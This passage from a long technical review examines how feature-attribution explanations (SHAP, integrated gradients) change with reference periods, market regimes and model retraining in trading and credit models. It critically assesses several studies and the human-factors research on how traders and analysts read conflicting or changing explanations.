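If the reference is a calm period with average momentum 0 and average volatility 1, momentum contributes 3 × (1 − 0) = +3 and volatility contributes −2 × (2 − 1) = −2. If the reference is a turbulent period with averages of 0.8 and 4, momentum contributes 3 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.6 and volatility contributes −2 × (2 − 4) = +4. Volatility's contribution has changed sign and is now the larger of the two, although the model, the day and the score are the same.

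Both explanations are correct. A volatility of 2 is high for a calm market, so it lowers the score compared with a typical calm day, but it is low for a turbulent market, so it raises the score compared with a typical turbulent day. A trader who takes the +4 to mean that higher volatility now raises the score is wrong, because more volatility would lower the score in either case.

A new reference is one of four things that can move volatility to the top of the list:

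| Cause | What changes in the example | Momentum | Volatility | Has the model's rule changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nothing yet: $m=1$, $v=2$, calm reference | +3 | −2 | – |
| New inputs | The next day has $m=0.2$ and $v=3$ | +0.6 | −4 | No |
| Retrained model | The rule becomes $m-2v$ | +1 | −2 | Yes |
| New reference | The turbulent period replaces the calm one | +0.6 | +4 | No |
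| Noise | A small sample of calm days has average volatility 0.4 instead of 1 | +3 | −3.2 | No |

Only retraining changes the strategy, meaning the rule that turns market data into trades. New inputs can still matter to a risk manager, because a fixed rule may take very different positions in a different market. In a more complicated model, they can also reveal behaviour that nobody had seen before. A new reference or a noisy sample doesn't affect what the firm trades.

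To isolate the effect of new inputs, the firm can run the old model on today's data with the old reference, if it has kept both. If two things have changed, the size of each effect can depend on which we change first. Suppose retraining cuts the momentum coefficient from 3 to 1, and momentum falls from 1 to 0.2. With the calm reference, momentum's attribution drops from 3 to 0.2. Retraining accounts for 2 of that 2.8 drop if we change the model first, but only 0.4 if we change the input first. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.2 for retraining and 1.6 for the new input. This is the Shapley calculation again, with causes in place of features. For a fixed model, such as one that approves loans, *ShapShift* (2026) similarly divides a change in the average prediction among changes in the make-up of particular subgroups.

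### Monitoring explanations for a shift

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) turn this kind of comparison into a monitoring method. They explain a fixed model's outputs on old and new data, and call the distance between the two sets of explanations the explanation shift. To detect it, they train a second model to tell old explanations from new ones. If it does no better than chance, the features are affecting the first model's output much as before. If it does better, its coefficients indicate which features have changed.

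Explanations can reveal changes that don't show up in a model's scores. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, the score is the sum of two features, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. If the features swap ranges, the distribution of scores stays the same but the attributions swap. A firm that watched only the scores would miss this. If the model and reference are fixed, the scores can't change while the attributions stay the same, because Shapley values with different totals can't all be the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) relies on both results.

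The guarantee fails if the firm updates the reference as the market moves. In the linear example, a day with $m=1.8$ and $v=5$ gets attributions of +3 for momentum and −2 for volatility when the turbulent period is the reference. The first day had the same attributions with the calm reference, but the score has fallen from −1 to −4.6. Updating the reference can therefore make explanations look steady while the outputs change a lot, so a monitor should probably keep at least one reference fixed.

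In simulations, the method also found changes that ordinary checks on the inputs missed. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on a target that multiplied two unrelated features, then gave the features a correlation of 0.2. Tests on each feature separately found no difference, but the distributions of their SHAP values differed clearly. When they shifted a feature unrelated to the target, the explanations stayed the same. These tests used 50,000 cases per period, about 200 times the number of trading days in a year, so a daily trading model would give much weaker signals. In real data from the American census, a model of commuting times trained on Californians in 2014 behaved most differently in Puerto Rico in 2018.

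The method can't detect concept shift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If momentum stops predicting returns, a fixed model will keep using it, and its explanations may look exactly as they did when the model was making money. Only actual outcomes can reveal the shift. A trader may see them within days, but a lender might wait years for defaults. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) describes an existing practice of watching attributions for signs of a failing model, but looks more directly at performance. It estimates which shifted features are hurting the model, then tests the estimate by shifting those features back and checking whether performance recovers.

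### Four trading agents on the Dow Jones

In an unusually detailed example from trading, Portelli trained four agents on the 30 shares of the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The agents are programs that learn to trade by trial and error from the returns they earn, and they are named after their learning algorithms: PPO, A2C, DDPG and TD3. They trained on data from January 2009 to June 2020 and then traded from July 2020 to June 2021. Their annualized returns in this test period ranged from 33% to 47%, compared with 34% for holding the index.

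The agents used several indicators for each share. RSI and CCI are momentum measures, and DX measures the strength of a trend. Bollinger bands are lines above and below a share's average price over the past 20 days, and they spread apart when the price becomes more volatile. In three representative 60-day windows, the top drivers were:

| Agent | August–September 2020 | November–December 2020 | April–May 2021 |
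|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | JPMorgan DX, Goldman Sachs DX, UnitedHealth CCI | Boeing lower band, Salesforce lower band, IBM lower band | Chevron lower band, Honeywell CCI, American Express RSI |
| DDPG | Johnson & Johnson upper band, Visa upper band, Walgreens upper band | American Express DX, Procter & Gamble RSI, Verizon CCI | Johnson & Johnson upper band, IBM RSI, UnitedHealth lower band |
| TD3 | JPMorgan upper band, IBM upper band, Visa upper band | McDonald's upper band, Microsoft CCI, Coca-Cola RSI | Honeywell upper band, Procter & Gamble upper band, Salesforce upper band |
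| A2C | Disney upper band, Johnson & Johnson DX, IBM RSI | Home Depot DX, Intel CCI, Merck RSI | Cisco RSI, Walgreens RSI, McDonald's CCI |

Only one feature, Johnson & Johnson's upper band, appears twice for the same agent. The analysis uses each agent's final trained version throughout, so the differences must come from new inputs, the reference or noise rather than retraining. Someone who received these lists every few months might mistakenly conclude that the agents kept changing their strategies.

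The rolling charts of integrated gradients also show upper bands becoming more prominent in later windows, especially for TD3. Portelli interprets this as a shift in the agents' focus as the regime changed, but rising prices could explain part of it. An upper band rises with the share price, which can move it further from zero, the reference used here. Its attribution can then grow even if the agent is no more sensitive to the band than before.

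The thesis also ranks drivers by regime. The top three were:

| Agent | Bullish | Sideways | Bearish |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Boeing lower band, Salesforce lower band, IBM lower band | JPMorgan DX, Goldman Sachs DX, UnitedHealth CCI | JPMorgan upper band, IBM upper band, McDonald's upper band |
| DDPG | American Express DX, Procter & Gamble RSI, Verizon CCI | Johnson & Johnson upper band, Visa upper band, Walgreens upper band | Johnson & Johnson upper band, Visa upper band, IBM RSI |
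| TD3 | JPMorgan upper band, IBM upper band, Visa upper band | Coca-Cola RSI, Honeywell upper band, Merck RSI | Honeywell upper band, Procter & Gamble upper band, Salesforce upper band |
| A2C | Disney upper band, Johnson & Johnson DX, IBM RSI | Merck RSI, Microsoft upper band, Apple DX | Disney upper band, Johnson & Johnson DX, IBM RSI |

Several of these lists are identical to lists in the first table. Each agent's drivers from August and September 2020 reappear here, as sideways drivers for PPO and DDPG and as bullish drivers for TD3 and A2C. This is possible even though all four agents traded in the same market, because days within a window can have different labels. But it suggests that some of these lists reflect particular weeks more than a type of market.

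The bearish column is especially weak because only 120 (0.4%) of the 30,276 decisions that the thesis sorts by regime are bearish. The total is close to four agents times 30 shares times 252 trading days, so the bearish decisions may all come from a single day. Portelli calls these entries indicative. A2C's top three are the same in bullish and bearish markets, which could mean that the agent treats the two alike or that there are too few bearish decisions to show a difference.

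### Whether the explainers converged

Portelli concludes that the explainers broadly converge on the same drivers. He used four: SHAP, integrated gradients, saliency and GradientSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that uses random references. To compare their top-20 lists, he used Kendall's τ, which for $n$ features without ties is

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

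| Agent | SHAP and integrated gradients | SHAP and GradientSHAP | Integrated gradients and saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| PPO | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| DDPG | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| TD3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

A τ of 0.82 means that two explainers ranked about 91% of feature pairs in the same order, and 0.09 means about 55%, barely better than chance. But τ is calculated only from features that appear on both lists, so it can't show whether the explainers select the same ones. Five shared features were enough for a score, so two explainers could disagree about 15 of their top 20 drivers and still get a perfect τ of 1. With only five shared features, even random orders produce a τ of at least 0.6 about 12% of the time.

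The measure also affects which explainers seem to agree. In the table, integrated gradients agree more with saliency than with SHAP for three of the four agents. The thesis also correlates the importance of all the features. By that measure, SHAP, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP correlate with one another at 0.92 to 0.98, and saliency is the outlier.

The split is sharper in the thesis's analysis of returns. For each explainer, Portelli fitted a linear regression to the average return in overlapping 60-day windows, using the features' attributions as inputs. The rank correlations between the sizes of the coefficients were 0.86 to 0.92 among SHAP, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, but only −0.12 to 0.15 between saliency and the other three. The first three are related methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The regression also uses little independent data, because the 251-day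 test period contains only four 60-day windows that don't overlap.

These results are easy to over-interpret. Portelli notes that PPO relied heavily on Boeing's lower band in late 2020, when the agent suffered its deepest loss, and treats the coincidence as informative. Yet in his analysis of returns, the same feature contributed positively in every window. Both findings might be true, but together they give no clear reason to blame the band for the loss.

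In his thesis, Portelli tested whether the top-ranked features matter to the agents' decisions. He trained a simple stand-in model to predict whether each agent would mostly buy, hold or sell. He then hid features by setting them to zero and measured the stand-in's accuracy, averaged over different numbers of hidden features. If the rankings are right, hiding top-ranked features should lower accuracy more than hiding random ones, and hiding low-ranked features should lower it less.

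| Agent | Nothing hidden | Most important hidden | Random features hidden | Least important hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.540 | 0.429 | 0.504 | 0.541 |
| A2C | 0.444 | 0.449 | 0.455 | 0.458 |
| DDPG | 0.508 | 0.515 | 0.496 | 0.532 |
| TD3 | 0.476 | 0.518 | 0.461 | 0.513 |

Only PPO shows a clear separation. A2C's results are in the right order but differ by less than 0.01. For DDPG and TD3, the stand-in did better with the supposedly most important features hidden than with random ones hidden, and slightly better than with nothing hidden. The cause may be the stand-in itself, which predicted the agents' actions poorly even with nothing hidden. Either way, the test supports the explanations for only one of the four agents, so the abstract's phrase "expected masking behaviour" overstates the result.

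Portelli also ranks SHAP as the best compromise between faithfulness and stability. But when he made small changes to the inputs, SHAP's explanations were the least stable of the four methods for every agent, and saliency's were the most stable. The masking results don't offset this instability, because they clearly favour the explanations only for PPO.

The explanations rank the Bollinger bands among the leading drivers for all four agents, but it is unclear whether the agents received the bands as inputs at all. One chapter of the thesis lists them as inputs, while an appendix describes them as calculated later, during the analysis of the explanations. If the appendix is right, attributions to the bands can't describe how the agents decided.

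The thesis gives good evidence that three related explainers produce similar overall rankings for these agents, but much weaker evidence that those rankings are faithful or show how the agents respond to different regimes. Portelli acknowledges that it covers only one group of shares, one test year and one random seed.

### How 12 novices rated the explanations

The thesis also tested the explanations on 12 people with some background in finance, mostly students and people early in their careers. Each saw seven cards on topics such as rolling attributions, market regimes and the stability of the explanations. Every card showed a chart, then a matching text written by a language model. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the explanations an average of 4.08 for clarity, 3.92 for how well they could act on them and 3.75 for trust. The gap between clarity and trust was wider when they were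 asked about individual cards, at 4.38 for clarity and 3.13 for trust. The trust questions for these cards included whether participants would rely on the explanation in real trading.

Eleven of the 12 participants wanted both charts and text in a trading assistant, and the other wanted text alone. For the chart of rolling SHAP values, nine found the combination easiest to understand and nobody chose the chart alone. This suggests that changing attributions are hard to read without help. However, participants always saw the chart before the text, so some of the text's appeal may come from the order.

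The study asked people whether the explanations seemed clear but didn't test whether they understood them. A participant could give a rolling chart a 5 for clarity while wrongly believing that each change in its colours meant a new strategy. The automatic checks on the texts wouldn't necessarily prevent this mistake. They flagged features that a text mentioned but the record of the decision didn't contain, but Portelli says they didn't directly detect wrong signs or unjustified claims about causes. In the linear example, a text wrongly saying that the model favours high volatility could pass, because volatility is in the record.

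### Grouping features into families

Agreement often rose when Portelli grouped the features into three families: momentum, trend direction and volatility bands. In the analysis of returns, the correlation between integrated gradients and saliency rose from 0.15 to 0.67 for DDPG and from 0.01 to 0.41 for PPO.

Grouping related indicators can be a sensible remedy when attributions shift between them. An explainer may attribute most of an agent's decisions to RSI in one month and to CCI in the next, even if the agent responds to momentum in much the same way. Adding the two attributions together removes this shift, which probably doesn't matter to a portfolio manager who wants to know how much the strategy depends on momentum.

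But some of the improvement comes from having fewer things to rank. Two random orderings of three families match exactly one time in six, while two random orderings of a hundred features almost never do. The thesis warns against taking its perfect family-level correlations literally, because there are few families and many ties. A fairer test would sort the features into three random groups many times and measure how much agreement rises. If the real families raise agreement no more than random groups do, grouping by family only hides the disagreement.

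How indicators are grouped into families can also affect the result. In the thesis, CCI is a momentum indicator in the analysis of returns but a trend indicator in the analysis of the agents' decision rules. DX is a measure of direction in the first analysis and is grouped with volatility in the second. Bollinger bands are also hard to place because they respond to both price levels and volatility. Moving an indicator to another family could change which family ranks highest, even if the attributions stay the same. Adding up the sizes of the attributions in each family also tends to favor large families.

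Grouping removes details that some readers need. If Boeing's lower band and Visa's upper band both count as volatility, readers can't tell from the summary whether the agent depends heavily on one company or on a faulty data feed. Opposite signs can also cancel out. If RSI gets +2 and CCI gets −1.9, the momentum family gets +0.1 and looks irrelevant, although both features had a large effect. Adding absolute values gives 3.9 but loses the direction. A firm can avoid most of these problems by reporting the families first and keeping the individual signed attributions underneath.

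### Choosing a reference for each regime

*Integrated Gradients in Finance*, a Columbia University poster by Chen and Chen, tests how much the reference matters in different regimes. The researchers trained two neural networks, a Transformer and a convolutional network, on 738 months of American share returns from 1963 to 2024. The networks predicted one portfolio's return from five common factors: the overall market and the return differences linked to company size, value, profitability and investment. The researchers split the months into three regimes twice, once with K-means clustering and once with a Bayesian method that estimates when the market's behaviour changed. Two other methods gave splits they couldn't use.

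The study then ran integrated gradients using six references, which were zero, the average, a random month, the lowest values, the highest values and an artificial extreme. Changing the reference could reverse a factor's sign or change the ranking. The lowest values raised attributions, while the highest and extreme values lowered them. For the Transformer, the lowest values gave the most stable explanations, with no factor changing direction between regimes. For the convolutional network, zero, the average and a random month were more reliable.

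Chen and Chen take the Transformer result to mean that the lowest values are the most reliable reference for that network, but at least part of the result has a simpler explanation. No input can be below its own minimum, so the distance from this reference is never negative, and the sign of the attribution depends only on the average gradient. In the linear example, momentum would never get a negative attribution and volatility would never get a positive one, whatever the regime. These signs correctly show the direction of each feature's effect, but they can't show whether today's volatility is high or low for the current market. The reference with the steadiest results may therefore be unable to show the change a trader wants to know about.

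The poster also recommends averaging over several reasonable references. In the linear example, averaging the calm and turbulent explanations gives +1.8 for momentum and +1 for volatility, the same result as comparing the day with a market halfway between the two. Such a market may never have existed. Showing both explanations with their references takes more space but is easier to interpret.

### Whether stress makes explanations less stable

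Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, found that small input changes designed to cause errors disturbed credit explanations more in stressed markets than in calm ones. The study used loans from the American online lender Lending Club in 2014 and 2015. It classed periods as calm if the VIX, an index of expected volatility in American shares, was below 15, and as stressed if it was above 20. The rank correlation between SHAP explanations before and after the changes was 0.89 in calm periods and 0.64 in stressed ones.

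However, the study trained a separate model for each period, so the difference doesn't show that a single model's explanations become less stable when the market does. The model for the stressed period was also trained on fewer loans, about 101,000 compared with 166,000 for the calm period. Neither year included a recession, so the result may not apply to a serious crisis.

Another reason for caution is that, before the changes, both models scored a perfect 1.0000 on AUROC, which measures how reliably a model ranks defaulters as riskier than other borrowers. Real defaults are never that predictable. Baviskar attributes the score to how easily the features separate the two groups, but a more likely cause is a feature that reveals the outcome, such as a payment record from after the default. If so, the explanations describe models that no lender could use to decide on a loan.

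The paper also suggests that unstable explanations could give an early warning, but its figures don't show that explanations deteriorate before AUROC does. It compares a 24.4% fall in its combined stability score with an 8.77% fall in AUROC, but the first is the difference between the calm and stressed models, and the second is the effect of changing the stressed model's inputs. The effect on estimated losses was slightly larger for the calm model (212.5%) than for the stressed one (197.8%), although the abstract says that stressed models suffered more.

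### When enforced stability hides a real change

A firm might train its model to keep its explanations steady. *SHAP-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust Interpretability in Asset Pricing* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, does this for models that predict the returns of American shares. The method alters the inputs during training, in directions chosen from the SHAP values, so that the model learns to rely less on features whose influence is fragile. The training data cover 1990 to 2010, and the final test covers 2020 to 2024, including the pandemic.

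The effect was large. The rank correlation between the explanations for different regimes rose from 0.20 to 0.90, and the variance of the SHAP values fell by more than 90%. The main drivers also changed, from momentum to steadier features such as volatility. The thesis claims that predictive performance didn't fall. But although the strongest useful setting gave the most stable explanations, a setting a tenth as large kept more of the economic signal.

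The new explanations may be faithful, because the training changed the model itself. The firm now has a different strategy that depends less on momentum. This is an improvement if the old model's use of momentum was mostly noise, but if momentum works differently in different regimes, the steadier model may have lost the ability to respond to those differences.

Suppose the best coefficient for momentum is +3 in calm markets and −1 in turbulent ones. A model that must use one coefficient for both, fitted to equal numbers of otherwise similar days from each, will have a coefficient of +1. Its explanations will be consistent, but the model will react too weakly to momentum in calm markets and in the wrong direction in turbulent ones. The change in the market will show up in the model's errors instead of its explanations.

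A firm can also stabilize only the explanation, by choosing a convenient reference, using longer windows or grouping features. The model keeps whatever ability it had to react to the market, but the report may no longer show when it does. This is probably worse for a risk manager, because positions can change without any sign of it in the explanation.

Either kind of stability needs a check that doesn't depend on the stabilized explanation. For a report it has smoothed, the firm can check the daily signed attributions, measured against a fixed reference. For a model trained to be stable, the firm can run an ordinary model alongside it and compare their errors in each regime. If the ordinary model's drivers change and it then predicts better than the stable model, the stable model is probably missing a real change. If the ordinary model's drivers change but its predictions are no better, the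 firm has little reason to prefer it.

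## What several or changing explanations demand of the reader

A trader who sees both the momentum list and the volatility list for one "sell" signal has more information than a trader who sees only one list, but she also has to compare them, notice where they conflict and decide whether the conflict matters for her trade. If she gets a new list every month, she also has to remember the old one. Psychologists call the mental effort a task requires its cognitive load.

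Conflicting or changing drivers probably add to the reader's cognitive load, and people probably respond by deciding more slowly or by taking a shortcut, such as reading only the top line or following the model. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by measuring how long people take to check longer explanations, how much a single explanation slows professionals down, and whether visible disagreement changes people's decisions. But none of these experiments varied disagreement or instability and reported the effect on cognitive load, so the claim that conflict itself makes explanations harder to use is an inference.

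### Measuring cognitive load

Response time is the simplest measure of effort, but it is ambiguous because people take longer both when a task is hard and when they choose to think carefully, and they speed up when they stop trying. Errors can show that a task has become too hard, although people often avoid them by slowing down. The NASA-TLX questionnaire asks people to rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, and their own effort, frustration and performance. It can pick up effort that response time and errors miss, but it depends on people judging their own effort well.

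The measures are more useful together. If people take longer but make no more errors, they are probably working harder to stay accurate. If they get faster and make more errors, they may have switched to a shortcut.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had TreeInterpreter, SHAP and LIME each list the six most important features for the same transactions in a fraud-detection task. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree and credits each feature with the changes in the prediction at its branching points. On average, its lists shared 53% of their features with SHAP's but only 23.5% with LIME's. Someone who read TreeInterpreter's list alongside SHAP's would therefore see about nine different features, or between ten and eleven alongside LIME's, and would still have to compare their order and signs.

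The psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. This limit matters less when the reader can see both lists on the screen than when a new list has replaced last month's. People can also get around it by grouping items, for example by remembering nine letters as CIA, FBI and NSA. Grouping momentum indicators into one family might help in the same way, provided the reader already knows which indicators the family contains.

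### Longer explanations take longer to check

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested how the size of an explanation affects the people who use it. They recruited 600 people online and showed them invented systems that recommended food or medicine to aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a set of if-then rules, and participants had to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules.

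In the experiments on length, explanations had 2, 6 or 10 lines. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to people's response time for food and 3.3 seconds for medicine, so ten lines took them almost half a minute longer than two. They also liked longer explanations less. In other experiments, each new concept, such as a rule defining "windy" for use in a later rule, added 8.4 seconds for food and 4.6 for medicine. People were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the condition instead of naming it. This is a reason to be cautious about feature families, since an unfamiliar label can take longer to process than the details it replaces.

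Narayanan and colleagues say that these changes had little effect on accuracy, but that may understate the effect of length. They describe a logistic regression, whose coefficients are normally log-odds, but the ones they report seem far too precise for that. If they are changes in the probability of a correct answer, going from two lines to ten lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points for food and 14 for medicine. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which probably reduced errors and lengthened response times.

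These figures don't measure how long a second list of drivers would take to read. A list is easier to scan than a set of linked rules, and none of the explanations contradicted each other. Longer explanations may also help, because the extra difficulty can push people to think more carefully.

An explanation can add information without adding load. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a virtual egg-cooking machine until it produced a soft-boiled egg. The machine's recommended settings came from Bayesian optimisation, a method that tries some settings and uses the results to choose what to try next. The explanations told people which settings to adjust and which to leave alone. People who received an explanation succeeded more often and needed fewer attempts, and the researchers found no increase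 in task load. Bar charts, lists of rules and text all worked equally well.

A likely reason is that the explanation saved people more work than it created, because they had fewer settings to experiment with. Two explanations that disagreed about which setting to adjust would remove much of that advantage. The egg study didn't test this, and its participants saw the result of every attempt, whereas a lender or long-term investor might wait years to see one.

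### What explanations did for fraud analysts

Jesus and colleagues also measured how explanations affected three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed online purchases that a fraud model was unsure about. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's fraud score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed six features, with red for those that raised the score and green for those that lowered it.

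With the score, the analysts became faster but less accurate. They judged only 51% of the purchases correctly, barely better than chance in a sample the researchers had chosen so that half were fraudulent. Accuracy was higher with each explainer than with the score alone, but neither the differences in accuracy nor those in time were statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, brought back the same analysts for a more realistic test. This time 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, and the analysts could escalate suspicious purchases to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 purchases, up from 200 or 300. The test also included two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a transaction's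 timestamp.

The main measure was no longer accuracy but the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes cost the shop. With the values that the researchers chose, it is

$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\,B+3\,F}{4\,L},$$

where $B$ is the total value of the legitimate purchases that analysts blocked, $F$ is the value of the fraudulent ones they approved, and $L$ is the value of all the legitimate ones. Blocking a legitimate $100 purchase therefore costs $80 in lost current and future sales, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Accuracy treats the two mistakes as equal. An analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, which is better than any result in the follow-up, but would have let all the fraud through.

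| Information shown | First study: seconds | First study: accuracy | Follow-up: seconds | Follow-up: accuracy | Follow-up: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 59.5 | 62.0% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 44.6 | 51.0% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Score and LIME | 50.3 | 58.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 45.7 | 59.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 43.0 | 56.5% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 10.0% |
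| Score and random features | – | – | 56.3 | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | – | – | 62.2 | 81.2% | 9.7% |

In the follow-up, the score improved accuracy instead of reducing it. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have done worse in the first study because they expected fraud to be rarer than it was. None of the explainers significantly changed regret or accuracy compared with the score alone, but TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

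The follow-up's times include a 600-second penalty for each escalated purchase, which the researchers added to account for the senior colleague's work. Without it, the averages are about 44 seconds with data only, 38 with the score, 42 with LIME and 48 to 49 with TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter. Most of the 28 seconds that the score seemed to save therefore came from fewer escalations. Compared with the score alone, the three real explainers added about 4 to 11 seconds, random features 11 and irrelevant ones 14, so much of the delay probably came from having six more lines to look at, whatever they contained.

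The analysts felt more confident with explanations even though their decisions didn't improve, so a questionnaire alone would have made the explainers look useful. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They could also tell that the sham explanations were worse and reported less confidence with them, but performed about as well with them as with the real ones.

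With only three analysts and a fixed order of conditions, practice could have affected the comparisons. Of the explanations, the analysts saw TreeSHAP's first and the sham ones last, by which time they may have learned to ignore the lists. They also saw only one explainer at a time, so neither study shows how they would have handled a conflict. But if one list slowed them down without improving their decisions, a second list that contradicted it would probably slow them down more.

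In interviews, the analysts suggested using explanations to highlight the relevant parts of the transaction screen. This seems better than adding another list, because it could reduce how much they have to read.

### Whether visible disagreement makes people more discerning

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer to see several explanations one after another or all at once. Their 20 participants, half of them new to machine learning, used DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the two arrangements, and 90% completed the task of comparing all three explanations.

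The study had ten people in each group, so it could have missed any difference that wasn't large. It also doesn't report time or cognitive load. The three methods also explained different things. Only KernelSHAP explained an individual decision. One of the others showed how a feature affects the model's predictions in general, and the other showed how much accuracy the model loses when a feature's values are shuffled.

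Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, directly varied disagreement between an AI system's assessments, rather than between explainers. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. A language model, GPT-5.1, judged each price from photographs alone, specifications alone, and both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The combined verdict was right for 75% of the cars, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

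If seeing the separate verdicts made people more discerning, the gap between how often they followed correct and wrong advice would grow. If it made them more reluctant to follow advice, they would follow both kinds less often.

| Separate verdicts | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 8.3 |
| Agreed, and shown | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 |
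| Disagreed, but hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% | 15.0 |
| Disagreed, and shown | 69.4% | 53.3% | 16.1 |

Visible disagreement did neither. Visible agreement made people follow the advice more often, even when it was wrong. Their decisions about those cars still improved overall, because the AI was right more often than they were, but they became worse at catching its mistakes.

Ignoring the disagreement was reasonable here, since it did not indicate whether the combined verdict was right. Participants could not have known this, though, because they got no feedback and nobody told them what a disagreement meant. Agreement was equally uninformative, yet participants found it persuasive. Both separate verdicts came from the same language model and could share its errors, much as two explainers that use the same reference can both attribute nothing to volatility. A trader who sees two matching lists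 might therefore trust them too much.

Mishra and colleagues timed each decision and asked about mental demand, effort and frustration, but they don't report the results. They also didn't record whether people looked at the separate verdicts, so some may have missed the disagreement.

Other experiments they cite give mixed results. Lu and colleagues found that a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on it less whether it was right or wrong, so they became more reluctant without getting better at spotting its errors. Kim and colleagues found that inconsistencies within one explanation reduced reliance specifically on incorrect answers. The results may differ because an answer that contradicts itself gives people something specific to check. Two lists of drivers often don't, because both can be correct answers to different questions.

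### Showing disagreement or hiding it

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) argues for caution about features on which explanations disagree. Its tool displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side, along with the number of decision rules that involve each range of a feature's values. For a model trained on German Credit, all three explainers agreed about the effect of an applicant's other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite effect. For age, TreeSHAP and LIME showed young applicants as riskier and several older groups as safer, while KernelSHAP showed little effect except for the youngest.

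Three experts tried the tool on weather data, and all agreed it would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Two were unsure whether they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the meteorologist, who had little background in explanation methods, found it hard to connect the rules with the attributions. These interviews are weak evidence that the tool prevents misplaced trust, because the fraud analysts' opinions of their explanations were a poor guide to the analysts' own performance.

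Some of the tool's warnings may also be false alarms. A feature can appear in many rules that apply to very few cases, so a high rule count next to a small attribution isn't necessarily a contradiction. Disagreement between explainers doesn't show that the model's decision is wrong. The trader's two lists give her reason to doubt her explanation of the "sell" signal, but if she ignores the signal itself, she may reject good advice.

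A warning about every difference would probably appear too often to be useful, since sampling noise can change the leading feature when SHAP is rerun. Firms should reduce that noise before anyone sees the explanation. If they hide the disagreements that remain, readers have less to interpret but can mistake one list of features for the whole reason behind a decision.

The full comparison is probably worth the effort for developers and risk managers, because they have time to investigate and can rerun the model. A trader or loan applicant may be better served by a short statement of what the disagreement means. Mishra and colleagues similarly suggest explaining the conflict instead of giving a separate explanation for each side. In work they cite by Reingold and colleagues, adding each model's attributions to a simple notice of disagreement could increase over-reliance.

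For the "sell" signal, the statement could be: "Volatility matters most compared with a calm market, and momentum matters most compared with an equally volatile one." If the trader wants to know when the signal will end, the firm can rerun the model with lower volatility and tell her the result. This answers her question and takes her less time than comparing two lists.

Mishra and colleagues also propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, so that agreement can't persuade people to follow wrong advice. They note that this helps only if disagreement predicts errors and people act on it. It may also stop working once people learn the rule, because they can then infer agreement when no separate assessments appear.

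When explanations change over time, the firm can show the old and new drivers side by side, so the reader doesn't have to remember the earlier ones, and say whether the model, the market data or the reference has changed. She would learn from a note such as "same model, new comparison period" that the strategy hasn't changed, which she couldn't work out from the two lists alone.

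## How people over-read a single explanation

Most people who get an explanation see one list of drivers for one decision, with no results from a second method and no note about the reference used. Even if the list describes the model accurately, they can draw conclusions it doesn't support.

### Four errors in reading one list

Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that a share will fall next week, and the trader's screen recommends selling. The model's average estimate over the reference period was 30%. SHAP attributes 25 of the 50 extra percentage points to the fall in the share's price over the past month, 15 to high volatility and 4 to heavy trading. The screen shows only these three of the model's 40 features.

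The trader may take the list as complete and overlook the other 37 features, whose effects could be larger than their net contribution of 6 points suggests. If ten of them each added 3 points and eight each subtracted 3, they would have moved the figure by 54 points in total, counting both increases and decreases, compared with 44 for the three features on her screen.

She may also think the drivers cause movements in the market. The 25 points measure how the past price fall affected the model's output. They don't show that falling prices make this share fall further, since the loss of a large customer might cause both the past fall and any future one. Afroogh and colleagues write that "explanation" in this field generally concerns "how a model works, not how the world works".

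A tidy list of attributions can also make the decision seem right. SHAP divides up whatever the model outputs, so the attributions would add up to 50 points even if the share were about to rise. The trader needs the model's record on similar days to judge whether to trust it.

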